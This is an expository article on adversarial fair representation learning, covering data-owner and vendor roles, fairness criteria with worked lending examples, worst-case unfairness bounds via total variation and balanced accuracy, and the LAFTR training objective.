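# Adversarial representation learning for fair downstream predictions

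## Data owners, prediction vendors and group fairness

Fair representation learning changes data about people before anyone trains a predictor on it. In its adversarial form, one model, the encoder, rewrites each person's record, and a second model, the adversary, learns to predict the person's demographic group from the rewritten record. The encoder learns to keep the record useful while making the adversary's predictions inaccurate. If this works, any classifier later trained on the rewritten data will treat the groups alike to within a stated margin, even if the person training it doesn't care about fairness.

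The setting comes from online advertising. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) discusses a Wall Street Journal report on the tracking network x+1, which recorded people's browsing, location and shopping and assigned each person to one of 66 market segments. One segment, "White Picket Fences", consisted of people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. The credit card company Capital One used the segment to decide which card to show a visitor to its site. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding minority groups towards worse credit offers.

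Dwork and colleagues split the task between a data owner, a trusted party that holds the data, and a vendor that wants to classify people. In their example, the owner is x+1 and the vendor is Capital One. The vendor expresses its goal as a loss function, and the owner classifies people to minimize that loss under a fairness constraint. This requires an owner willing to run every vendor's classification. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) described a looser arrangement, in which the owner sells a dataset to a prediction vendor, and the vendor trains its own model and sells the predictions to an advertiser. The owner has no control over that model and can only choose the form of the data it sells.

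### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

The obvious approach for a data owner is to delete the column for sex, race or age before giving the data to a prediction vendor. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because other features usually predict the deleted one.

Redlining is the classic example of how an address can stand in for a deleted group column. Lenders refuse or limit services in certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or are people of colour. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods of equal size, and 90% of the north belongs to group 0 while 90% of the south belongs to group 1. A lender that approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south approves 90% of group 0 and 10% of group 1, without ever seeing the group column.

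An address is an easy proxy to spot. Dwork and colleagues were more worried about months or years of online activity, where group membership may be spread across the whole history. They cite a study of Facebook friendships in which a man's interest in men could be predicted from the sexual preferences of his male friends, so deleting his own entry would hide very little. A model that maximises accuracy will use such a proxy if it helps, even if nobody knows the proxy exists. The owner therefore has to alter the other features too.

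Let X be a person's features, A the sensitive attribute (0 or 1) and Y the outcome that a vendor wants to predict (0 or 1). The encoder f turns X into a representation Z = f(X), though some encoders also take A as an input. The vendor's classifier g turns Z into a prediction Ŷ = g(Z). The vendor sees only Z, both when training g and when applying it to new people. A useful encoder falls between copying X into Z, which protects nobody, and giving everyone the same Z, which is perfectly fair but useless for predicting Y.

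### Three definitions of equal treatment

Suppose a lender has 200 loan applicants, 100 in each group, with Y = 1 for those who would repay. Sixty applicants in group 0 would repay and 40 would default, compared with 30 and 70 in group 1. The lender approves 48 repayers and 4 defaulters from group 0, and 21 repayers and 14 defaulters from group 1.

Demographic parity, which Dwork and colleagues call statistical parity, requires equal rates of positive predictions:

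P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The demographic parity distance is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. If a lender approves 52% of group 0 and 35% of group 1, the distance is 0.17.

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, compares like with like. It requires equal rates among people who share the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

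The equalized odds distance adds the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates. The lender wrongly approves 10% of group 0's defaulters and 20% of group 1's. It wrongly refuses 20% of group 0's repayers and 30% of group 1's. The distance is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

Equal opportunity keeps only the half of that condition that concerns the advantaged outcome, here repayment:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

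The lender approves 80% of the repayers in group 0 and 70% of those in group 1, a gap of 0.10. (Madras and colleagues condition on Y = 0 instead. The choice depends on which outcome counts as the advantage.)

These criteria can disagree sharply about the same people. The table sets the lender beside three other rules for the same 200 applicants.

| Rule | Approved in group 0 | Approved in group 1 | Demographic parity distance | Equalized odds distance | Equal opportunity gap |
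|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender above | 48 repayers, 4 defaulters | 21 repayers, 14 defaulters | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Perfect prediction | 60 repayers | 30 repayers | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 approvals per group, repayers first | 45 repayers | 30 repayers, 15 defaulters | 0 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Same approval rate for repayers | 48 repayers, 4 defaulters | 24 repayers, 21 defaulters | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0 |

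A perfect predictor has the worst demographic parity distance of the four. The rule that achieves parity gets 30 of the 200 decisions wrong and has the worst equalized odds distance.

Equalized odds and demographic parity can both hold only if the two groups repay at the same rate or the lender approves defaulters as readily as repayers. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate u. If a share p₀ of group 0 and a share p₁ of group 1 would repay, their approval rates are t·p₀ + u·(1 − p₀) and t·p₁ + u·(1 − p₁). The demographic parity distance is the absolute difference between these rates, |t − u| × |p₀ − p₁|, which is zero only if p₀ = p₁ or t = u.

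Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity because it forbids the perfect predictor, yet allows a lender to pick qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the lender accepts the same percentage of each group. Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version, in which a vendor selects unqualified members of a group to build a case against that group later.

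Equalized odds treats the recorded outcomes Y as correct. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) point out in *Provably Fair Representations* that a measure that ignores the historical decisions may be more suitable when those decisions were biased. Demographic parity does not use Y, so it is also practical for a data owner who does not know what the vendor will predict and therefore has no outcomes to condition on.

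### Sanitise once, classify many times

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) proposed that an impartial party clean the data once, so that any vendor could run any unmodified classification algorithm on the result and get a fair classifier. Dwork and colleagues had already shown that a mapping which treats similar people similarly keeps that property under any further processing of its output. However, their mapping required someone to supply a measure of how similar two people are, and it covered only a fixed set of individuals. Zemel and colleagues learned their mapping from data, so it also applied to people outside the training set.

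Their encoder uses a small set of prototypes, which are points in the same space as people's features. It gives each person a probability of belonging to each prototype, higher for the nearer ones:

P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

where vₖ is the k-th prototype and d is a distance. Training moves the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of three terms. One is the gap between the two groups' average probabilities, added up over all prototypes. Another is the error in reconstructing a person's features from the prototypes, which keeps the representation informative, and the last is the error in predicting a label.

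Zemel and colleagues tested whether a representation could be reused for a new prediction task on Adult, a dataset of 45,222 people that records whether each person earns more than $50,000. They trained the encoder with income as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute, leaving age out of the inputs. Then, acting as a new vendor, they trained a linear predictor of age on the representation. Compared with a linear predictor trained on the original features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the gap between the sexes in positive predictions fell by more than 97%.

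This result is encouraging, but it comes from one extra task on one dataset, and matching average probabilities only guarantees equal averages for linear scores. The training objective matches the groups' average probabilities, while the representation in the reuse test was each person's full list of probabilities. For example, with two prototypes, everyone in group 0 might have probability 0.5 for the first, while half of group 1 has 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The averages are equal, so any linear score has the same average in both groups, but a vendor that approves everyone above 0.6 approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 0. The vendor could not produce this gap if the owner released only one prototype per person, drawn at random with those probabilities. For the guarantee to cover any classifier, the whole distribution of Z has to match across the groups, and the worst-case theorem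 turns any remaining mismatch into a bound.

### Whom the owner has to guard against

How strict the encoder must be depends on who receives the data. Madras and colleagues describe an indifferent vendor, which maximises accuracy and ignores fairness, and an adversarial vendor, which deliberately discriminates by the sensitive attribute. The indifferent vendor can also discriminate, though unintentionally, because a model that fits historical data well can reproduce the past discrimination they contain. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) adds a fairness-driven vendor, which looks for a rule that is fair and still reasonably accurate.

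Lechner and colleagues attach a different test to each of them:

- For the adversarial vendor, *every* classifier on the representation must be fair. The representation's worst-case unfairness is the largest fairness distance that any such classifier reaches.
- For the indifferent vendor, only the classifiers with the lowest error need to be fair.
- For the fairness-driven vendor, it is enough that *one* classifier exists with error at most ε and unfairness at most η.

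A bound on what the adversarial vendor can do also covers the indifferent vendor, since it applies to the most accurate classifier among others, but a bound for the indifferent vendor does not cover the adversarial one. Lechner and colleagues also note that a vendor with only a finite sample may not find the most accurate classifier, in which case a guarantee about that classifier gives little assurance about the one in use. Both points favour preparing for the adversarial vendor, which is what training an encoder against a simulated adversary does.

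A fairness-driven vendor may need the information that the encoder removes. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering, while the most talented in the majority go into finance. An organisation that looks for talent without knowing who belongs to which group may select for economics and choose the wrong members of the minority. The correction method of Hardt and colleagues also needs the sensitive attribute at prediction time, because it adjusts the decision rule separately for each group.

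Lechner and colleagues prove a general form of this tension. Adding a feature to a representation never lowers its worst-case unfairness, and it never prevents a fairness-driven vendor from using a fair and accurate rule that was already available. An owner who withholds information to restrain the worst vendor may therefore deprive the best one of such a rule. With an indifferent vendor, the same feature can help or harm fairness, depending on which other features accompany it.

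### A regulator, and the law on data roles

All of this assumes that somebody checks the data owner's work. McNamara and colleagues add a regulator to the two parties. In their lending example, the data owner is a credit bureau, the prediction vendor is a bank and the regulator is a government authority. The bureau learns an encoder from people's features and sensitive attributes and gives the bank only the encoded data. The bank trains on this data and its own records of who repaid. The bureau then encodes each new application, and the bank decides whether to lend. The bureau gives the regulator guarantees about fairness. It gives the bank guarantees about how useful the encoded data remain and about the "cost of mistrust", which is what the bank loses compared with a trusted party that has full access to the data.

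They separate the roles because of incentives. A bank earns money from accurate predictions, possibly at the expense of fairness, so they make another party responsible for fairness. They also see a danger in letting the vendor do the testing. If a representation is judged fair because one particular model failed to discriminate with it, a vendor that cares only about accuracy has a reason to test with a weak model, get a clean result and then deploy a strong one. They therefore demand guarantees that hold for every model.

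The data owner's incentives deserve the same suspicion. A bureau that sells data can probably charge more for data that predict better, and Madras and colleagues observe that an owner maximises a vendor's utility by handing over as much data as possible. McNamara and colleagues argue that the scheme improves transparency even when one organisation plays several of the roles. But a regulator that accepts the bureau's figures without checking them is only trusting the bureau instead of the vendor.

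In *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) treat the data owner as a "data controller" and the vendor as a "data processor" under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They cite Article 4 and Recital 71 for the controller's responsibility for discriminatory use. They argue that any contract between the two will be incomplete because the controller cannot foresee which algorithms the processor will run, so the controller does better to release only fair representations.

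The law's text supports part of this. Article 4, in Chapter I, *General provisions*, defines a controller as whoever "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data and a processor as whoever processes the data on the controller's behalf. These definitions impose no duty. The duty to comply with the regulation's principles, and to be able to demonstrate compliance, comes from Article 5, as the European Commission explains in its guidance. Under Recital 71, which PANELFIT's *GDPR provisions* reproduces, a controller that profiles people "should" use procedures that prevent discriminatory effects on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion or health. A recital guides how the articles are interpreted but is not binding by itself.

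It is less certain that the vendor counts as a processor. According to the European Data Protection Board's guidance on the GDPR, a processor must follow the controller's instructions, though these may leave it free to choose suitable technical means. That freedom could include the choice of classifier, which Gitiaux and Rangwala worry the contract leaves open. But a processor that sets its own purposes for processing data becomes a controller for that processing. A vendor that buys data and sells predictions for its own profit looks much more like a controller, with duties of its own. The argument from the owner's liability therefore applies better to an owner who hires a vendor than to one who sells data to it.

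## The largest unfairness a representation allows

A data owner who expects an adversarial vendor wants a limit that no vendor can exceed. That limit is the representation's worst-case unfairness. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, write it as a supremum (roughly, a maximum) over every model that a vendor could build on the representation:

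worst-case unfairness = sup over g of |P(g(Z) = 1 | A = 0) − P(g(Z) = 1 | A = 1)|

The search includes classifiers that nobody would have a reason to train, and there are too many to try them all. A representation with only 20 possible values already allows more than a million yes-or-no classifiers. Madras and colleagues instead bound the unfairness of every classifier using a single prediction problem, which is to guess a person's group from Z. If the owner knows how well the best possible adversary does at this, they can calculate the worst-case unfairness with simple arithmetic.

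### From classifiers to total variation distance

A yes-or-no classifier approves some values of Z and refuses the rest. Let S be the set of approved values, and let P₀(S) and P₁(S) be the shares of group 0 and group 1 whose representation falls in S. These shares are the two groups' approval rates, so the classifier's demographic parity distance is |P₀(S) − P₁(S)|.

The total variation distance between the groups' representations is the largest value of the same expression:

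TV = sup over S of |P₀(S) − P₁(S)|

Classifiers correspond one-to-one with sets of approved values, so the two suprema range over the same numbers, and worst-case unfairness equals total variation distance. If Z has finitely many values, the distance is half the sum of |P₀(z) − P₁(z)| over all of them. It is 0 when the two groups have identical distributions, and 1 when no value of Z occurs in both groups.

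In the earlier example with two prototypes, the groups' averages matched but no value occurred in both groups, so the total variation distance was 1. A vendor that approves exactly the people whose value is 0.5 approves everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1. Releasing one randomly drawn prototype per person reduces the distance to 0.

### From total variation to balanced accuracy

Let h be an adversary that predicts A from Z. Its balanced accuracy is

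BA(h) = ½ [P(h(Z) = 0 | A = 0) + P(h(Z) = 1 | A = 1)]

An adversary that ignores Z has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, whatever the sizes of the groups. Its ordinary accuracy can be much higher. If 90% of people belong to group 0, an adversary that always predicts group 0 is right 90% of the time.

Now let S be the set of values for which h predicts group 1. The adversary is right about a share 1 − P₀(S) of group 0 and a share P₁(S) of group 1, so

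2 × BA(h) − 1 = P₁(S) − P₀(S)

The right-hand side is the gap between two approval rates again, this time with a sign. Reversing all of the adversary's predictions reverses the sign, so the best adversary, h*, reaches the largest absolute gap that any set allows. This gives the full chain:

worst-case unfairness = TV = 2 × BA(h*) − 1

The best adversary, h*, predicts group 1 for each value of Z that is at least as likely in group 1 as in group 0, and group 0 for the rest (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023, *FARE*). Adding any other value to S would shrink P₁(S) − P₀(S). In McNamara and colleagues' version of the rule, the adversary predicts group 1 if a person's chance of belonging to group 1, given Z, is at least group 1's share of the population.

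Luo and colleagues add a third way to compute a classifier's demographic parity distance, as |Cov(Ŷ, A)| / Var(A). Var(A) depends only on group sizes, so the vendor that discriminates most is the one whose predictions have the largest absolute covariance with group membership.

### The proof by turning a classifier into an adversary

Madras and colleagues prove the bound by starting from the vendor's classifier. They score an adversary by

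L(h) = E₀[1 − h] + E₁[h] − 1

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over group 0 and group 1. This score is just 2 × BA(h) − 1.

Take any classifier g, and suppose that it approves group 0 at least as often as group 1. Build an adversary that predicts the opposite of g, so that it guesses group 0 for everyone g approves and group 1 for everyone g refuses. Its score is

L(1 − g) = E₀[g] + E₁[1 − g] − 1 = E₀[g] − E₁[g]

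which is the demographic parity distance of g. If g favours group 1 instead, g itself serves as the adversary and the same calculation works. Either way, some adversary scores exactly as high as g is unfair. The best adversary scores at least as high as that one, so L(h*) is at least the demographic parity distance of g. Since g was arbitrary, the bound holds for every classifier.

The lender from the earlier table approves 52% of group 0 and 35% of group 1. Someone who sees only its decisions can guess "group 0" for each approval and "group 1" for each refusal. These guesses are right for 52% of group 0 and 65% of group 1, a balanced accuracy of 0.585. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives 0.17, the lender's demographic parity distance. Any unfair classifier can be used this way to detect group membership, so nobody can build a very unfair classifier from Z unless a good detector can also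 be built from it.

### An example with three values

Suppose Z has three possible values. They occur with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group 0, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in group 1. There are only eight yes-or-no classifiers, so we can check them all.

| Values approved | Approval rate in group 0 | Approval rate in group 1 | Demographic parity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
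| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| First and second | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| First and third | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Second and third | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The worst case is 0.3. The total variation formula, ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3), gives the same number without the list. The adversary does best by guessing group 0 on the first value and group 1 on the third, and its guess on the second makes no difference. If it guesses group 1 there, it correctly identifies 50% of group 0 and 80% of group 1. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.65, which also gives 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3.

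The example also shows why the adversary should receive Z itself. Madras and colleagues point out that the adversary in their proof uses only the decisions of g. Training an adversary on those decisions alone would measure the unfairness of one classifier, and penalising that adversary would be equivalent to adding the demographic parity distance to the classifier's training objective, as earlier methods did. If the owner's classifier approves only the second value, an adversary limited to its decisions can do no better than 0.5, and the owner would conclude that the data are perfectly fair. An adversary that receives Z reaches 0.65, which shows that another vendor could produce a gap of 0.3.

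### Why the vendor's task need not be known

The chain of equalities does not involve the outcome Y. A vendor's task affects which classifier it picks, but the owner's bound already covers every classifier it could pick. In the three-value example, a vendor predicting an illness that is common only among people with the second value might end up with no gap, while a vendor predicting a purchase that is common only among people with the first value might end up with a gap of 0.3. The owner cannot tell in advance which vendor will use the representation, but neither vendor's gap can exceed 0.3.

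The owner can compute the bound from Z and A alone, without the vendor's labels. McNamara and colleagues consider this setting realistic because the labels may come from the vendor's confidential transactions, such as a bank's past loans.

The vendor's training method and any further processing of Z don't change the worst case, because the result is still a function of Z. An adversarial vendor also can't widen the gap by deciding partly at random. Suppose it approves a person with representation z with probability r(z). The gap E₀[r] − E₁[r] is largest when r(z) is 1 for every value more common in group 0 and 0 for every other value, which is an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. Madras and colleagues need this extension to probabilities because gradient-based training requires classifiers and adversaries with continuous outputs. For more than two groups, Luo and colleagues measure the largest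 gap between any pair, so the worst case becomes the largest total variation distance between any pair.

Because the bound covers every task, it may be far too pessimistic about a particular vendor. Half of the classifiers in the table have no gap.

### The same bound from error rates and from entropy

McNamara and colleagues had already derived this bound in terms of the balanced error rate, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy. For any classifier on the representation,

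demographic parity distance ≤ 1 − 2 × (lowest balanced error rate at predicting A)

In the three-value example, the lowest balanced error rate is 0.35, which again gives a maximum unfairness of 0.3. They also prove that the bound is tight by showing that a vendor can reach it by using the best predictor of A as its classifier.

They were concerned about estimating this quantity in practice. The best adversary switches its prediction abruptly when the probability of group 1 crosses a threshold, so errors in the estimated probabilities can change its predictions. As an alternative they use the conditional entropy H(A|Z), which is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about a person's group after seeing Z. For a single probability p, the uncertainty is

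H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and H(A|Z) averages this over people, with p = P(A = 1 | Z). Their second bound is

demographic parity distance ≤ 1 − H_b⁻¹(H(A|Z)) / max(P(A = 0), P(A = 1))

where H_b⁻¹ returns the probability between 0 and ½ that has the given uncertainty. The more uncertainty remains, the smaller the possible gap. With equally large groups, the three-value example leaves 0.904 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1, and the bound comes to 0.36. This is a valid limit but a looser one than the true worst case of 0.3.

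### Equalized odds

For equalized odds the comparison is between people with the same outcome, so Madras and colleagues let the adversary see Y as well as Z. Write E₀₁ for the average over people in group 0 with Y = 1, and likewise for the other three combinations, with the group first and the outcome second. The adversary's score is

L(h) = E₀₀[1 − h] + E₁₀[h] + E₀₁[1 − h] + E₁₁[h] − 2

The four averages are the adversary's accuracies on the four combinations. If the adversary always guesses the same group, these accuracies add up to 2, so its score is 0.

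The proof uses the earlier trick once for each outcome. Among people with Y = 0, the adversary copies g or reverses it, whichever does better, and its two accuracies add up to 1 plus the gap in false positive rates. Among people with Y = 1 it makes the same choice afresh, and its accuracies add up to 1 plus the gap in false negative rates. After subtracting 2, the score is exactly the equalized odds distance of g, and the best adversary scores at least as high. (In the last step of their printed proof, Madras and colleagues have h in place of 1 − h in the term for group 0 with Y = 1. Their definition of the score is correct, and the slip doesn't affect the result.)

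The lender shows why the adversary needs Y. Among defaulters it approves group 1 more often (20% against 10%), so an approval points to group 1. Among repayers it approves group 0 more often (80% against 70%), so an approval points to group 0. An adversary that knows the outcome can use both clues:

0.9 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.3 − 2 = 0.20

This is the lender's equalized odds distance. An adversary that sees the lender's decisions but not the outcomes has to interpret an approval the same way for everyone. If it always takes an approval as a sign of group 1, its score is 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.7 − 2 = 0, because the two clues cancel out. Its score is also 0 if it takes an approval as a sign of the other group.

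The bound for equalized odds is safe but, unlike the one for demographic parity, it isn't always tight. The best adversary's score is the sum of two total variation distances, one for each outcome. The adversary can use a different rule for each outcome, but a vendor needs one rule for both because it doesn't know the outcome when it makes a prediction. Suppose the three-value probabilities above describe the defaulters, and the repayers have probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in group 0 and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 in group 1. Each total variation distance is 0.3, so the adversary scores 0.6. However, the largest gap among repayers requires treating the second value differently from the other two, and that rule produces no gap among defaulters. The most unfair classifier reaches only 0.45, for example by approving just the first value.

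For equal opportunity, the adversary's score includes only the people with the advantaged outcome. This leaves a single total variation distance, and the bound is tight again.

With both of these criteria, the bound again depends on the task. The owner needs labels to compute it, and it applies only to the outcome those labels record. A bound computed for loan repayment does not limit the equalized odds distance of a vendor that predicts illness.

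### A small difference can hide a bad ratio

All these bounds limit the difference between two rates, but some standards use their ratio. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, use the 80% rule advocated by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In their version, a selection process has disparate impact if the minority's selection rate is 80% of the majority's or less. They note that the Supreme Court has resisted a rigid mathematical formula, and that an employer can defend disparate impact by showing business necessity.

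Feldman and colleagues were also early to connect this kind of unfairness to the prediction of group membership. Suppose a process selects a share β of the minority and breaks the 80% rule. It then selects at least 1.25β of the majority, a difference of at least β/4. An adversary that predicts "majority" for everyone selected, and "minority" for everyone else, therefore has a balanced error rate of at most ½ − β/8. This bound is 0.45 when β = 0.4, which is noticeably better than chance, but 0.4975 when β = 0.02, which a data owner could hardly distinguish from chance. Feldman and colleagues noted that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers β and makes the discrimination harder to detect.

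A lemma in *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) gives an exact relation between the ratio and the balanced error rate. In terms of approval rates, if u is the lower rate and d is the difference, it amounts to

ratio of rates = u / (u + d)

The same difference of two percentage points can therefore be trivial or total:

| Lower approval rate | Higher approval rate | Difference | Ratio |
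|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 8% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 2% | 0.02 | 0 |

The last row can occur under a very strong guarantee. Suppose one value of Z occurs for 2% of group 0 and nobody in group 1, and everyone else shares a second value. The total variation distance is 0.02 and the best balanced accuracy is 0.51, so the representation looks almost perfectly fair. But with 10,000 people in each group, a vendor that approves only people with the rare value approves 200 from group 0 and none from group 1. This matters most for highly selective decisions, such as hiring for a few posts, where low approval rates are normal.

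McNamara and colleagues prove that, in general, the ratio can be arbitrarily bad however close the lowest balanced error rate is to ½. They also derive the correct bound for the ratio, which depends on the single most revealing value of Z. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of group 0's approval rate to group 1's can never be lower than the smallest value of P₀(z) / P₁(z). A vendor reaches that minimum by approving only people with the value of z where it occurs. (Swapping the groups gives the bound for vendors that favour group 0.) In the three-value example the minimum is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so a vendor can break the 80% rule by a wide margin.

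An owner who wants to promise a good ratio therefore has to control every value of Z, however few people have it. Total variation distance is a poor measure for this because a value held only by 2% of one group adds at most 0.02 to it. A bound on the difference still helps when a vendor approves many people. If worst-case unfairness is d, the ratio is at least 0.8 whenever the less favoured group's approval rate is at least 4d.

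### What the theorem assumes

The limit is correct only if the adversary is the best one possible. A weaker adversary gives a number that is too low, so a real adversary's score shows only that at least this much unfairness is possible. If the owner's adversary reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.55 in the three-value example, the owner would report a limit of 0.1, but a vendor's unfairness could be as high as 0.3. Madras and colleagues therefore want the adversary to be as strong as possible. Finding the best adversary requires knowing how likely each value is in each group. This is easy with three values, but Jovanović and colleagues point out that it is intractable for neural network encoders. Vendors do find stronger models than the adversary used in training.

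The probabilities also have to be those of the whole population, not of the owner's sample. Suppose Z consists of numbers with so many decimal places that no two people in the sample share a value. An adversary that memorises the sample then has a balanced accuracy of 1 on it, even if the two groups have identical distributions in the population. An estimated bound that is too low is more dangerous for an owner. Luo and colleagues warn that this can happen when the method overfits to the training and validation data, and that the representation may then fail on new people. A certificate has to allow for this sampling error.

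Finally, the vendor must have no data other than Z. If it also has other data W about the same people, its classifiers can use both, and the relevant total variation distance is between the groups' joint distributions of Z and W. This distance is at least as large as the one for Z alone, and it can be much larger. In the earlier redlining example, a vendor that knows people's addresses can reach a demographic parity distance of 0.8, even if the owner's representation has a worst-case unfairness of 0.

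## Training an encoder against an adversary

The worst-case theorem gives a data owner a quantity to minimise, which is the score of the best adversary that predicts the sensitive attribute from the representation. The owner cannot find that adversary when the encoder is a neural network, so they train a second network in its place and adjust the encoder to lower that network's score.

### Where the method came from

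*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. Schmidhuber wanted to rewrite data as a list of binary features, each independent of the others. An adversary tried to predict each feature from the rest, and the encoder learned features that the adversary could not predict. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used a similar contest to generate images, with one network producing synthetic images and another trying to tell them from real ones.

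Fairness research took this approach directly from domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one source of data has to work on another. Ganin and colleagues trained an encoder so that an adversary could not tell which source an example came from. Edwards and Storkey replaced the two sources with two demographic groups. Their encoder minimised a weighted sum of the error in reconstructing X from Z, the error in predicting Y from Z, and the adversary's success at predicting A from Z. They also proved a forerunner of the worst-case theorem, which covers only classifiers of a kind that the adversary could have learned.

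They compared their method with the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues on Adult and on about 100,000 US hospital records, where the task was to predict readmission and the sensitive attribute was race. They tried 100 random settings of each method on each of five splits of the data. They scored the results by accuracy minus t times the demographic parity distance, with t ranging from 0 to 3. The adversarial method scored higher at every t on both datasets, and the difference was statistically significant for most values of t.

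### The LAFTR objective

In 2018, Madras and colleagues kept this three-part structure but changed how the adversary is scored. Their method, Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations (LAFTR), trains four networks together.

| Network | Input | Output | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder f | X, and optionally A | Z | Produces the data that the owner will release |
| Classifier g | Z | A prediction of Y | Simulates an indifferent vendor |
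| Decoder k | Z and A | A reconstruction of X | Keeps information that other vendors may need |
| Adversary h | Z, and also Y for equalized odds | A prediction of A | Simulates an adversarial vendor |

The objective is

L = α × L_C(g(Z), Y) + β × L_Dec(k(Z, A), X) + γ × L_Adv(h(Z), A)

L_C is the classifier's error, L_Dec is the reconstruction error and L_Adv is the adversary's score. The encoder, classifier and decoder minimise the expected value of L, while the adversary maximises it:

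min over f, g, k of max over h of E[L]

The weights α, β and γ set the balance between usefulness and fairness. Suppose one encoder yields a classification error of 0.15 and an adversary score of 0.20, while another yields an error of 0.17 and a score of 0.05. With α = 1 and β = 0, the first encoder has the lower weighted sum if γ = 0.1 (0.170 against 0.175), and the second has the lower sum if γ = 1 (0.22 against 0.35).

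If α and β were both zero, the encoder could defeat the adversary by giving everyone the same Z. An owner who knows the vendor's task can drop the decoder, and one who doesn't can drop the classifier. The decoder receives A directly, so the encoder can leave group membership out of Z without making the reconstruction worse.

L_Adv is the score from the worst-case theorem, computed from a sample. For demographic parity, it can be written in terms of the adversary's absolute error:

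L_Adv = 1 − (average of |h(Z) − 0| in group 0) − (average of |h(Z) − 1| in group 1)

The scores for equalized odds and equal opportunity carry over in the same way.

### The training loop

Madras and colleagues train the four networks by alternating small steps:

1. Draw a batch of people (64 in their experiments) and encode them.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Change the encoder, classifier and decoder slightly in the direction that lowers L fastest.
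3. Hold those three networks fixed. Change the adversary slightly in the direction that raises L fastest.
4. Repeat with new batches. At the end, keep the encoder and discard the other three networks.

In step 2, the encoder learns from the gradient of L_Adv, computed through the adversary. This gradient measures how a small change to each number in Z would affect the adversary's guess, and the encoder moves Z in the direction that makes the guess worse.

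Ganin and colleagues introduced a shortcut called gradient reversal, which updates all the networks in one pass. The adversary learns to predict A as usual, but its gradient changes sign before reaching the encoder. The reversed gradient pushes the encoder to make A harder to predict.

Solving the min-max problem exactly requires training the adversary fully after every change to the encoder. Edwards and Storkey call this unrealistic and instead alternate single steps between the encoder and the adversary. They do not prove that this procedure converges, but note that it would stay at a solution if it reached one.

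### Cross-entropy or absolute error

Edwards and Storkey trained their adversary with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities:

−E[A log h(Z) + (1 − A) log(1 − h(Z))]

Madras and colleagues object that this loss does not measure the gap between the groups, especially when one group is much larger. In their example, the representation takes only two values, and 5% of people belong to group 1. The table gives the share of the population in each cell.

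| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Z = 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In group 0, 0.03 / 0.95 = 3.2% of people have Z = 1, compared with 0.02 / 0.05 = 40% in group 1. A vendor that approves only people with Z = 1 produces the worst-case gap, about 0.368.

The adversary with the lowest cross-entropy outputs the true probability of group 1, which is 0.032 for Z = 0 and 0.4 for Z = 1. Both are below 0.5, so an adversary that guesses with a threshold of 0.5 guesses group 0 for everybody and finds a gap of 0. Guessing group 0 for everybody also gives higher ordinary accuracy than following Z, at 95% rather than 94%.

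However, the fault lies in the threshold, not in what the cross-entropy adversary learned. McNamara and colleagues set the threshold at group 1's share of the population, which is 0.05 here. With that threshold, the same two outputs predict group 0 when Z = 0 and group 1 when Z = 1, which recovers the full 0.368.

The threshold is also not used in training, because the encoder's updates depend on the loss itself. In this example, an adversary that ignores Z has a cross-entropy of 0.199, and the best one that uses Z has 0.167. (Madras and colleagues print −0.051, which does not follow from their formula.) To raise the best adversary's loss from 0.167 to 0.199, the encoder must make Z independent of A, which also brings the gap to 0. With an optimal adversary, both losses therefore have the same target.

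The objection is still right that cross-entropy does not give a useful limit on unfairness. The entropy bound of McNamara and colleagues gives 0.96 for this table, far above the true value of 0.368. With groups this unequal, the bound would be 0.95 even if Z contained no information about group membership. An owner who trains with cross-entropy should therefore measure the adversary's balanced accuracy separately.

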